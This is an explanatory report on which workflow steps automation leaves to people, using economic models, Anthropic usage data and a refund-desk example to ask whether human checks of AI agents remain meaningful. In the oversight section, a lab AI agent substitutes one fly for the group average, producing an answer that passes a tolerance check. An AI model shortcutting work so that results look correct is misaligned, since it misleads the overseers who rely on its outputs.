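# Which Tasks Are Automated Last, and Whether People Keep Real Oversight

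## What automation leaves people to do

Workflow automation is the practice of giving the parts of a job to machines, usually a few at a time. A *workflow* is an ordered series of steps that together produce one result, such as a paid insurance claim or a released computer program. A *step* is the smallest unit of work in a workflow, and it may be done by a person, a machine, or a machine with a person checking. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) counts a process as automated if a machine has taken over even one task or one link between two tasks. People do the *remaining work*. Depending largely on which steps were automated first, this may include decisions that shape the result, or it may amount to clicking "approve" on something a machine has already settled.

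A customer might write to a shop to say that a jacket arrived torn. Someone receives the message, opens a file, checks the claim against the shop's refund policy (bought in the last 30 days, not worn, receipt attached), decides whether to refund and how much, and pays. Some weeks later, someone audits a sample of refunds for mistakes and fraud.

If the shop first automates receiving requests and paying refunds, with a web form and a bank transfer, the clerk no longer does the typing but still checks each request and decides whether to refund it. If the shop starts in the middle instead, an AI agent (a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions by itself) reads the request, checks the policy and proposes £80, and the clerk presses a button to release the money. The clerk's name is still on every refund, but the agent in effect makes the decision. The shop might also automate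 everything except the audit. The auditor then sees each refund only after the money has gone, but if managers listen, one audit finding can change the rule for thousands of later customers.

A shop can also leave all five steps to people and automate only the handoffs between them. *What is Business Process Automation Anyway?* (2025), an analysis of what automation vendors sell, treats this as a separate product from automating single steps. The clerks' tasks look the same, but software now routes the requests to them. Around 80% of the vendors offer such decision rules. Only around 30% offer a way to escalate stalled work, such as an approval request that nobody has answered.

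Part of the work left to people is *judgement*, which means deciding what is wanted or what matters, rather than predicting or carrying out. Estimating the chance that the customer tore the jacket is prediction, while deciding that the shop would rather pay a few liars than turn away one honest customer is judgement. People also handle *exceptions*, which are cases that the automated system cannot handle or is not allowed to, such as a gift with no receipt or a refund above a set limit. Some exceptions require judgement, but others only require repairs. *SHIELDA* (2025) recounts that older scripted automation fails when a button moves on the screen or someone renames a field in a form. The person who steps in then makes repairs that require no judgement about refunds.

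*Ethical review* is a check on whether an action or product would harm or wrong people, with the power to change or stop it. At the refund desk, a reviewer might notice that the policy turns down customers more often when they write poor English, and suspend the policy. *Sign-off* is a person's formal approval of a result that a system has prepared. It may involve judgement or ethical review, or the person may simply click to approve.

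### What machines can do, what firms hand over, what law and custom reserve

Predictions about which work people will keep often conflate three questions that can have quite different answers: which steps machines can do, which steps organisations choose to automate, and which steps law or custom reserves for people.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared 2023 ratings of whether a language model could make a task at least twice as fast with records of what people did with Claude at work. In computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were rated feasible, while Claude covered 33%. The reasons for this gap are more informative than its size, because Claude is only one product and the 33% covers one period. Anthropic's reasons include limits of the models, legal constraints, software requirements and human verification steps. One of its examples is authorising drug refills,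 a task that was rated fully feasible but that Anthropic had not seen Claude do.

What an AI system can do depends on the information it has as well as on its model. Canale (2026) points out in *The Last Human Gate*, a study of automated corporate reviews, that a model cannot recover a missing fact by generating a plausible answer. If no photograph of a jacket exists, neither a clerk nor an AI agent can tell from the file whether it was torn.

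Automating most of the cases in a workflow can increase the total human work, which matters when choosing what to automate. Canale shows this by counting all the human work that remains after automation, including exceptions, verification, correction and maintenance. In an invented example, a clerk handles 100 refund requests. 80 are easy and take 5 minutes each, and 20 are hard and take 20 minutes each, for a total of 800 minutes. An agent then takes over the easy requests. The clerk spends 2 minutes checking each of the agent's results (160 minutes), and the hard requests now take 35 minutes each (700 minutes) because the clerk starts them without having worked on the easy ones. The total rises to 860 minutes, an hour more than before.

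Economists have modeled which steps a firm should automate first, but firms do not necessarily start with the dull ones. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises product teams to look for workflows that have so far been hard to automate. It gives refund approval as its example of work that involves "nuanced judgment, exceptions, or context-sensitive decisions".

Some work stays with people by custom, whatever machines can do. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a survey in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating 30% of the occupations with AI as it stood, and 58% when they imagined AI that outperformed people at lower cost. However good the AI, they opposed automating the work of clergy, childcare workers and therapists, but not that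 of clerks. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), a study of the UK civil service, considers tasks instead of whole occupations. It instructed a language model to leave people any task that needs physical presence, a specific person's accountability or legal authority, trust built through an ongoing relationship, or judgement on a contested value.

The law formally reserves some steps for people. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. Refusing someone a state benefit is significant enough to count, but a decision about a torn jacket probably is not. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) explains that a company cannot avoid the rule by adding a token human review. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects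 Article 22 with an €825 million fine on Uber.

Legislators can also withdraw or delay such protection. The UK used to ban these decisions with narrow exceptions, but since 5 February 2026 the new Data (Use and Access) Act has broadly allowed them with safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. In the EU, the AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, among other duties, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal*. Those duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment has delayed them to 2 December 2027 for many systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

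### Two expectations

Many people who write about automation expect machines to take over routine work and leave people with judgement and the hard cases, which they consider better and more important work. A refund clerk, for example, would end up writing the refund policy. *Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation* (2025), a mathematical model of how people and machines divide a workflow, settles into a state where machines produce and a "workflow conductor" curates and verifies. It treats this as a lasting arrangement, not a stage on the way to full automation. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), which is about software engineering with AI agents, argues that human judgement is becoming the scarce resource, so people should settle ambiguous requirements and define which consequences are acceptable, and leave routine triage and log reading to agents.

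Others expect people to be left with whatever tasks the machine could not do, a bundle that nobody designed as a job. *Contesting the Idea of Progress*, an essay in the labour journal New Labor Forum, argues that AI is degrading human labour rather than abolishing it. It argues that employers have long used technology to break craft work into semi-skilled pieces and hide the people who do them, to get the work done more cheaply. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw a similar conclusion from research on attention. People who use AI agents approve one prompt after another until they stop looking closely, which the literature calls approval fatigue. Long use of automation also erodes the skills that checking requires, an irony that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983.

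Neither side has shown that its outcome holds in general. The conductor model identifies the division of labour that performs best under its assumptions, but firms may not choose it. The case for scraps relies on the history of mechanisation and on studies of other kinds of automated system, and some of the remaining jobs are clearly good. The two pictures also overlap. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* warns that automation can leave people with rare and difficult cases while taking away the routine practice they need to deal with them. For example, a clerk who handles only the two strangest refunds in every hundred must use judgement on each one, but may slowly get worse at it.

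### Leverage

How demanding the remaining work is tells us little about whether it matters. For that the useful idea is *leverage*: how far a person's decision at a given step can change the final outcome. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, give the most practical way to test for it. They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was trying out AI agents on ordinary research tasks. *Human oversight*, in their sense, is the work of supervising agents so that people can recognise failures and deal with them, and it needs four things:

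- Knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, and how it tends to fail.
- Observation of what it is doing, including intermediate steps and assumptions as well as the final output.
- Control over how it works, for instance by limiting its tools and data or forbidding some actions.
- Timely intervention, meaning the chance to pause, redirect, undo or stop the work before errors compound.

The last of these depends on the others, because a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done. A confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what happened, and in the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders had put most of their effort into intervention and some into control.

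One of their laboratory cases shows why the account matters. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, averaging first for each fly and then across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within tolerance, and anyone who checked only the answer would have passed it.

The refund clerk with the approve button can lack any of the four. The clerk lacks knowledge, for example, if nobody has told them that the agent cannot open photographs. They then take "no evidence of damage" to mean that the jacket is undamaged.

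Observation can fail because the person checking an agent's work sees too little information or too much. A clerk approving a refund may see only a name, £80 and the words "policy check passed", and miss that the agent matched the wrong order, which happened to have the same price. Showing everything is hardly better, because a clerk with 200 refunds to process won't read a long log for each one. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents produced a 7,230-word log while answering one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

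An approval button often gives a person less control than it appears to. In the approval mechanism that OpenAI documents for developers, the model selects an action and the run pauses until a person approves or rejects it. A clerk with only those options can refuse the £80 payment but cannot reduce it to £40 or ask for a photograph. If the shop requires approval only for payments, the clerk never sees the customers whom the agent has turned down, and so cannot help those it wrongly refused.

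Approval can also come too late or too early to be a real check. The agent may already have emailed the customer to promise the refund, or the reviewer may have given approval months ago. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes "persistent trust grants", where a reviewer approves a pattern once and later operations that match it go through without further review. AWS recommends these only for routine operations. But a clerk who approved "damaged on arrival, under £100" in March would not review matching claims in June, even if fraudsters had learned the wording by then.

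The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has arrived at much the same test in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) describes human involvement as meaningful when the reviewer can influence the outcome, has the authority to alter it, understands the system, weighs the relevant data and steps in before the decision takes effect. Every decision needs this involvement, so spot checks do not count.

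Employers who use automated recruitment tools have often fallen short of real oversight. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most of the employers the regulator dealt with believed that the tools only supported their managers' decisions. In its case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked on each one. The manager could see the candidates' answers and had the authority to overrule the score, but didn't review the answers properly, a failure that a high volume of applications makes likely. Passi and Singh want employers to assign oversight only to people who are also given the time, training and authority to do it. Without these, the person becomes what Madeleine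 Clare Elish has called a "moral crumple zone", someone who can be blamed for harm but is poorly placed to prevent it.

### Four questions for any workflow

The same questions apply to a cockpit or an AI laboratory as to a refund desk:

1. What did the organisation automate first, and why? The machine may have been good at that step, or the step may have been expensive, or no law stood in the way.
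2. What did people keep? It could be judgement, exceptions, ethical review, sign-off or some mixture, and job titles are a poor guide to which.
3. Could those people change the outcome? Here the four conditions apply, both to what the system permits and to what a person with a full queue actually does.
4. Did the organisation later automate the remaining work too? OpenAI's guide sends large refunds to a person, but only "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows".

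## Economic predictions of which tasks people keep

Economists have several models of what happens to a job when machines take over part of it, and their predictions about what people keep differ. Most of the models divide a job into tasks, each covering one or more steps of a workflow. Economists usually build these models to explain pay and employment, so a model can be right about wages and still be of little use for understanding leverage.

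### Routine tasks and tacit knowledge

David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave the standard account in 2003. They called a task *routine* if people can spell out its rules fully enough for a machine to follow, as with adding up the day's refunds or welding the same joint on every car. They argued that as computers became cheaper, firms would move routine tasks to them and people would keep two kinds of non-routine work. One was problem-solving and communication, which computers make more productive. The other was manual work in changing surroundings, such as driving a lorry, which the computers of the time barely affected.

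Programmers could not automate the non-routine tasks because these rely on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, give the examples of riding a bicycle, making a compelling argument and recognising a friend in a baby photograph. People learn to do these things by practice and cannot state the explicit rules a programmer needs. Whether a task could be automated therefore had little to do with how hard people find it, and computers could run a payroll decades before any machine could clear a restaurant table.

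Machine learning made it possible to automate tasks without writing down rules for them, and language models extended this to most work done in writing. A refund clerk may feel that a complaint reads like a scam without being able to say why. A model can learn to tell the difference if the shop has 50,000 old complaints marked honest or fraudulent. Autor and Thompson consider this ability to learn from examples the real break with earlier machines. There is no longer good reason to expect people to keep a task just because nobody can write down its rules.

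The routine-task model also only partly fit the evidence from its own period. Employment fell in jobs made up largely of routine tasks, as the model predicted, but pay in those jobs often rose. Machines have not always taken over simple work first, either. Autor and Thompson point to the factories of the early nineteenth century, which eliminated the jobs of skilled handloom weavers and left people to do the simple, gruelling work of feeding the machines.

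### Prediction and judgement

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, argue that AI lowers the price of prediction. Decisions require judgement as well as prediction. When the price of one input to a decision falls, people use more of it, and the inputs that go with it become more valuable. So they expect AI to raise the value of human judgement.

The refund desk shows how this works. Let *p* be the probability that a claim for £80 is false, and let *J* be what it costs the shop, in money and reputation, to turn away an honest customer. The shop should refuse the claim if

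*p* × 80 > (1 − *p*) × *J*.

Finding *p* is prediction, and setting *J* is judgement. Better prediction can make the choice of *J* matter. Suppose the shop can't tell customers apart and knows only that 10% of claims are false. It should pay everyone whether *J* is £80 or £320, so it doesn't need to think hard about *J*. But suppose a model picks out some claims that are 60% likely to be false. Refusing one of these saves an expected £48. If *J* is £80, the expected loss from refusing an honest customer is £32, so the shop should refuse. If *J* is £320, the expected loss is £128, so it should pay.

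Hiring shows some sign of this. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that the company's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise and implementation. But Anthropic is only one company, was studied by its own economists, and uses AI far more heavily than most.

Judgement can also become more valuable without many people getting to exercise it. The shop's owner can spend one afternoon setting *J* for every refund that year. That decision has a large effect, but it doesn't give twenty clerks anything to do. The clerks keep judgement only if cases differ in ways the owner could not foresee, or if the owner wants someone to decide case by case.

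Prediction and judgement also overlap. If clerks have decided thousands of refunds, a model can estimate the *J* they were implicitly using and apply it, because predicting what the owner would want is still prediction. People are then left to judge new kinds of case and whether the old choices were good.

### Knowledge hierarchies

Luis Garicano's model, published in 2000, explains why organisations pass hard problems upward. Knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, so it is wasteful for everyone to know everything. Suppose ten clerks each take 40 refund requests a day and can settle nine out of ten. They pass the remaining 40 of the day's 400 requests to a manager who knows the rare cases. The manager's knowledge is available for all 400 requests, but the manager spends time on only those 40. In this model, the most knowledgeable person handles only the exceptions.

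Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs add AI to such a hierarchy. Their AI agents all have the same level of knowledge, and a firm with enough computing power can run many of them. Which tasks people keep depends on that level. If the AI knows less than most people, it makes the first attempt at each problem, and people move towards solving the problems it cannot solve. If it knows more than most people, they make the first attempt and pass the hard problems to the AI.

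Both common expectations about automation fit this model. People would keep judgement and hard cases if AI enters at the bottom, but only leftover tasks if it enters at the top. A firm could move from the first outcome to the second without deciding to, by upgrading its AI system each year.

Ide and Talamàs also find that AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people if it can work alone and the least knowledgeable if it can only advise, though total output is lower when it can only advise.

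The weak point is the assumption that people and machines rank problems by difficulty in the same way. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, classified a million conversations with Claude from November 2025. Claude succeeded at about 70% of tasks that needed less than a high school education and 66% of college-level tasks. Users choose what to bring to Claude, so these are not representative samples of easy and hard work. Still, if the schooling a task requires makes so little difference to Claude's success, a firm can't assume that its AI's mistakes will be on the cases people find hard.

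A hierarchy also works only if those at the bottom know when they need help. A clerk who has never seen a gift return will ask the manager, but an AI agent may apply the wrong rule and issue a refund. The manager then sees only the cases the agent flags as difficult, which may not include many of those it got wrong.

### The O-ring model

Michael Kremer named his 1993 O-ring model after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. One bad part can ruin a whole product, so the model multiplies the qualities of the tasks together instead of adding them. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over a task and performs it at a given quality, the worker spreads the freed time over the remaining tasks and does them better.

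Suppose a clerk spends six hours on a day's refunds, split among three tasks: collecting the evidence, deciding, and writing to the customer. Spending *h* hours on a task gives a quality of *h*/(*h* + 1), so two hours give 67%, three give 75% and six give 86%. A refund counts as right only if all three tasks go well. The shop can buy a machine that collects evidence at 95% quality and another that writes letters at 60%.

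| What the shop automates | Clerk's hours on each remaining task | Evidence × decision × letter | Refunds handled right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 | 30% |
| Letters only | 3 | 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.60 | 34% |
| Evidence only | 3 | 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.75 | 53% |
| Evidence and letters | 6 | 0.95 × 0.86 × 0.60 | 49% |

The letter machine is worse than the clerk, who manages 67%, but it still helps if the shop buys nothing else, because it gives the clerk more time for the other two tasks. Once the shop has the evidence machine, adding the letter machine does harm, because the evidence machine has already freed enough time for the clerk to write letters at 75%. Gans and Goldfarb conclude more generally that automating one task changes the return to automating others. Ranking tasks by how well a machine does each one will therefore often give the wrong order of automation. Such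 a ranking can also be wrong because a firm may give AI a step that people do better if AI also does the steps around it, as Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*.

Leverage can also be calculated in the model. Before automation, raising the quality of the clerk's decision by one percentage point adds 0.44 points to the final result (0.67 × 0.67). With the evidence machine, it adds 0.71 points (0.95 × 0.75). The person's decision matters more because less goes wrong elsewhere. Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise workers' income for the same reason.

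All of this depends on the clerk keeping the freed time. Suppose the queue is long and the manager triples the number of refunds. The clerk then has one hour for each remaining task per batch, and the share handled right falls to 24% (0.95 × 0.50 × 0.50), which is worse than with no machine. But because the shop handles three times as many refunds, it gets more of them right each day than if it handled the original number at 53%. A manager who counts only correct refunds would choose this, and the clerk would have less time for each decision than before automation.

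There is some evidence that automating one task lets people put more effort into the one that remains. *Automation Enables Specialization* describes a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally scan goods and collect payment. Cashiers who scanned faster took longer over the payments. The experimenters also rotated cashiers between this job and a redesigned one, and the results supported the same idea. But scanning groceries faster has little to do with judgement, and freed time goes to whatever task is left, whether or not it is important.

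The protection also ends if machines can do everything in the job. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, argues that this is more likely in jobs with few tasks. Fitting AI into an organisation is expensive, and a firm has more reason to pay for it if it can automate the whole job rather than one task. On this view, a clerk who only checks receipts and pays refunds is more likely to be replaced than one who also trains staff and deals with suppliers.

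### Expert and inexpert tasks

The O-ring model treats the worker's skill as given. In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson instead ask who will be able to do a job after some of its tasks are automated. They start with two occupations that computers changed heavily between 1980 and 2018. For accounting clerks, computers took over mostly simple tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and left the problem-solving. Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while employment fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. For inventory clerks, computers took over the harder tasks, such as computing prices, and left counting and stocking. Pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while employment rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million.

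This pattern follows from assuming that people with more expertise can do everything that people with less can do, but not the reverse, and that each worker in an occupation must do all of its remaining tasks. If automation removes the hardest task, more people qualify for the job, so employment rises and pay falls. If it removes the easy tasks, fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. The effect of automating a task therefore depends on the occupation. Proofreading, for example, is expert work for an editorial assistant but a chore for a professor.

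Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 US occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had been removed or added, and they measured expertise by how rare and specialised the words in each description were. Wages rose by about 18% where an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation. Employment moved the opposite way. This also explains why pay often rose in routine jobs, since in many of them the routine tasks had required less expertise than the rest of the work.

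The evidence on pay is good, but the explanation for employment is less certain. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerks might have become so productive that firms needed fewer of them. The bundling assumption is also less reliable for predicting the future than for explaining the past, because firms can redesign jobs. In *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), Gans describes a hospital where AI begins to read scans. The hospital could create one broad job that combines talking to other doctors with supervising the AI, or it could assign each task to a different specialist. People keep the same tasks either way, but the two choices reward different skills.

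The expertise a task requires also doesn't determine its leverage, meaning how much it affects what people do next. A measure of expertise based on rare words gives "decide whether to pay the customer" a low score, however much depends on the decision. Reconciling two sets of accounts is a highly expert task, but it may not change what anyone does next.

### Taking Claude's tasks out of the job

Appel and colleagues applied the idea to AI with a calculation based on what people use Claude for. They asked whether AI causes *job deskilling*, where a job's remaining tasks need less skill than the original mix. This differs from skill loss, where a person gets worse at a task because a machine now usually does it.

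They began with O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. O*NET doesn't give an education level for each task, so they trained a statistical model to predict years of schooling from a task's wording, using the education typical of whole occupations. The model can rate a task well above the usual level for its occupation. Legal secretaries typically have 12 years of schooling, but the model predicts 17.7 years for searching databases for relevant court decisions, because that task resembles what lawyers and paralegals do. They then removed every task that appeared in their Claude data and examined the predicted schooling for the remaining tasks.

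Tasks across the US economy averaged 13.2 years of schooling, and the ones people used Claude for averaged 14.4. Removing the tasks people used Claude for therefore lowers the average, and Appel and colleagues conclude that the net effect is deskilling. The size of the drop depends on how much work those tasks represent. If they made up a fifth of all work, the remaining work would average 12.9 years, about four months less.

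Travel agents are among those who lose the more skilled part of their job. Claude covers planning and selling tours (13.5 years of education) and working out their cost (13.4), which leaves printing or requesting tickets (12.0) and collecting payment (11.5). Property managers instead lose less skilled tasks, such as keeping sales records (12.8) and comparing rents with the market (12.6), and still secure loans, negotiate with architects and meet with boards.

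Years of schooling are a rough measure of expertise. Appel and colleagues point out that connecting wires to circuit breakers, an electrician's task, counts as low-education in their data, although Autor and Thompson would call it expert. But the largest assumption is that once people do a task with Claude, it is no longer part of the job.

### Whether the tasks leave

Much of the evidence suggests that people often keep doing a task after they start using AI for it, at least at first. In the same November 2025 data, 52% of conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer product, were what Anthropic calls augmentation, where the user learns something, gets feedback or works on a task together with Claude. Another 45% were automation, where the user hands over the task with little further input. Appel and colleagues' coverage measures also include tasks that appeared in as few as 15 conversations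 out of a million, so a task can be counted because a few travel agents asked Claude to sketch a tour, even if travel agents still plan tours themselves.

Handing a task to AI may create new work, which a calculation that only removes tasks leaves out. Claude fails at about a third of college-level tasks, and someone has to notice and fix those failures. Appel and colleagues suggest that this could make professionals' expertise more valuable, because they would need it to assess Claude's work. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to keep track of the agents.

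Delegation doesn't rise steadily across later editions of the Economic Index. Anthropic's March 2026 edition found slightly more augmentation on Claude.ai in February than in November, and a sharp fall in automation among businesses that connect to Claude through its programming interface (API). People who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task and more likely to go back and forth with it. Their conversations were also more likely to succeed, even on the same kinds of task. At the same time, coding was moving from the chat product to the API, where work is more automated overall. So individual users can become more involved even as work overall shifts to settings where people are less involved.

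The June 2026 edition compares the same kinds of work across products. A typical conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, Anthropic's product for office tasks. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the typical session contained one human prompt. Anthropic also rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher. About two thirds of this difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and a gap remained when the same type of model did the work. How much people decide therefore depends partly on the product they use, which none of the models above would predict.

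The ratings also fit poorly with the theory that people keep judgement. Claude had the least autonomy in calculations and translations, where the request largely fixes the answer, and the most in building websites, games and presentations, which involve many choices. People seem willing to let the machine decide what is wanted in such work, perhaps because they can look at the result and ask for changes.

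People appear to stay more involved in better-paid work. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many user turns as those from the lowest-paid third, and Claude also produced more per turn. Anthropic reads this as AI supporting those workers more than displacing them. That is plausible, but the number of turns is a poor measure of influence, because a user can take several turns just to approve Claude's work without changing anything.

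Anthropic also linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their usage. People most often said that AI would never be able to do the parts of their jobs that need judgement, awareness of context and reasoning about the particular situation. When estimating the share of their tasks that AI could already do, people with at least 15 years of experience answered about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year. Experienced workers may know about parts of the job that newcomers haven't seen, but they also have more reason to believe that experience is hard to replace. Nearly 60% of all respondents expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their tasks within a year.

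Employers are also changing jobs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but less hiring, and the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles. Because the study covers only Anthropic's customers, it provides little evidence about firms that tried AI and gave up. But it fits Gans's objection to calculations that hold jobs fixed. In *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks*, Cawley (2026) quotes Anthropic on one such approach, which moved people towards "the tasks that AI can't yet accomplish", so their jobs have to be redefined each time the AI improves.

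### Whether any task stays human

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models what happens if that process continues. Work produces data, data makes machines better at the work, and better machines take over more of it. In the authors' words, labour "trains its own replacement". For instance, when a shop's clerks settle refunds for three years, they also produce three years of examples that an AI system can learn from.

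Whether machines eventually do every task depends on two quantities: σ, how easily the economy can replace the product of one task with that of another, and η, how much more productive machines become as they get more data. The economy becomes fully automated in the long run if σ is no greater than 1/η. For example, if η is 0.5, this happens when σ is 2 or less.

The reason is almost the reverse of the O-ring argument. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the ones machines do badly limit total output, so the economy has to keep doing a lot of them, which generates the data machines lacked. A bottleneck may therefore raise a worker's pay at first but speed up the automation of the same task later. Farboodi and colleagues find that wages in this case rise at first and then stagnate. When tasks are easy to substitute, the economy can concentrate on those where machines already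 have plenty of data. The other tasks never generate enough data, so people keep some of them permanently and wages continue to grow.

That second outcome disappears if data from one task also helps with others, and a chain of such links connects every task to every other. Full automation then follows whatever the values of σ and η. General-purpose language models make this a realistic possibility, since training on one kind of writing or reasoning often improves performance in another.

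Full automation could still be very far away. In the version of the model with a fixed amount of capital, the share of tasks done by people falls as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before. For a long time, people keep doing a "fat tail" of tasks that machines could do, because people cost less than the computing power needed.

The model leaves out law and custom, so it cannot be used to predict whether people will still want a human therapist or judge. It also treats every task as a source of usable data. Some of the decisions that matter most for oversight are rare, and it may take years to learn whether they were right. A company might suspend a product on ethical grounds twice in a decade, which leaves very little data for training a machine. People could therefore keep such decisions for longer than the model implies, unless machines can apply lessons from other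 tasks. But where cost alone determines who does what, people keep the tasks that are cheapest to leave with them, and those may not include any that let them change the outcome.

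## Why human checks move to the end of a run of AI steps

When AI does several steps in a row, a firm can have a person check every result or only the last one. Checking every result can use up most of the time that AI saves. Checking only the last is cheaper, but mistakes can build up before anyone looks. Demirer and colleagues model this choice and find that the cheapest arrangement can leave people with a single check at the end, even when the run includes a step that people do better than AI.

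### The cost of a chain

The model allows three ways of doing a step. In a *manual* step, a person does the work without AI. In an *augmented* step, AI does the work and a person checks the output. In an *automated* step, the AI's output goes to another AI step without a person checking it. An *AI chain* is a run of consecutive AI steps in which only the last is augmented and the rest are automated. A single AI step between two manual ones is always checked, so automated steps occur only inside a chain.

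For example, a data scientist might define a business question, find the data, build the analysis, draft a report and present it. If AI does the middle three steps as one chain, the data scientist reads the draft report but never looks at the data or the analysis separately.

Suppose that checking the last output takes *t* minutes and that AI succeeds at each step with probability *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on. The chain produces a good output only if every step succeeds. If the person finds a failure, AI runs the whole chain again and the person checks again. The expected human time is

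*t* ÷ (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ).

Nobody checks the earlier steps, so they add no checking time. For the firm, the only downside of adding a step to the chain is some extra failed attempts.

Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with three unnamed steps. At the refund desk, the steps might be the following, with times in minutes:

| Step | Doing it by hand | Checking one AI attempt | AI success rate | AI alone, checked until right |
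|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather the evidence | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Decide on the refund | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Write to the customer | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If we choose between the clerk and AI separately for each step, based on which takes less of the clerk's time, the clerk gathers the evidence and decides, and AI writes the letter. The clerk then spends 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps and the clerk checks only the letter, the clerk spends 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), or 15.6 minutes.

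So AI makes the decision, although it gets 70% of decisions wrong and the clerk could decide in 6 minutes. This avoids a check on the step before, in which AI gathers the evidence. AI does that reliably, but checking the evidence takes as long as gathering it, so the shop saves time only if nobody checks. If the clerk made the decision, the run of AI steps would end before it, and someone would have to check the evidence or gather it by hand.

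The clerk could also check the decision and then the letter separately, which would take 16.7 minutes by the same formula. The shop stops checking the decision to save about one minute per refund.

People can also lose a step suddenly. In a second example, Demirer and colleagues keep only the last two steps and let AI improve gradually. The firm uses no AI until AI succeeds at the easy step half the time, then gives it that step. When its success rate on that step reaches about 92%, the firm chains both steps, although AI still fails at the hard one more than half the time. After a small improvement in AI, a firm may therefore take a decision away from a person who is still better at making it.

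In the long run, firms can redesign jobs too. A worker who checks only the last output of a chain of AI steps needs only enough skill to judge that output, so the shop could hire someone at a lower wage who can judge a letter but has never decided a refund.

### When the checker misses errors

All these figures assume that the checker spots every failure. That assumption matters a lot here, because about 74% of the letters the clerk sees from the three-step chain are bad, and 94% of those rest on a wrong decision.

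Demirer and colleagues don't relax this assumption, but the effect of relaxing it can be calculated from their numbers. Suppose the clerk misses one bad output in ten and never rejects a good one. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 257 are good, and the clerk accepts them all. The clerk also accepts 74 of the 743 bad ones, so 74 of the 331 accepted outputs, or about 22%, are wrong. If the clerk gathers the evidence and decides without error, and AI writes only the letter, the same miss rate leaves about 1% wrong. To reach 1% with the whole chain, the clerk could miss no more than one bad output in about 290.

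When the clerk misses errors, the chain also looks more efficient. The clerk accepts an output sooner, so the average time per refund falls from 15.6 minutes to 12.1. A manager who tracks only that average would prefer the less careful clerk.

One in ten is only an illustration, since real detection rates vary with the task, but there are good reasons to expect checkers to miss some errors. A polite, well-written letter may give no hint that the shop is refusing an honest customer. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents another mathematical model, which treats checking as a matter of degree. A quick look finds obvious errors, but finding the rest may mean redoing the calculation, consulting other sources or asking an expert. In that model, a worker who finds an error must also redo the task, so careful checking creates more work for the checker.

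Demirer and colleagues also assume that checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step alone. They acknowledge that a longer chain might take longer to check, but argue that chaining is still worthwhile if the extra time is small enough. In the refund example, giving AI the decision is still worthwhile, but skipping a separate check of the decision is only barely so. If spotting a bad decision from the letter takes even 20 seconds longer than checking the letter alone, checking the decision directly becomes faster.

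Better AI would reduce the number of bad outputs, but people may then miss a larger share of them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which is about AI in areas where errors cause serious harm, cites evidence that human inspectors are more likely to miss rare errors than common ones. An increase in volume can also outweigh a gain in accuracy. If AI triples the number of applications an agency receives and better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals rise by 50%.

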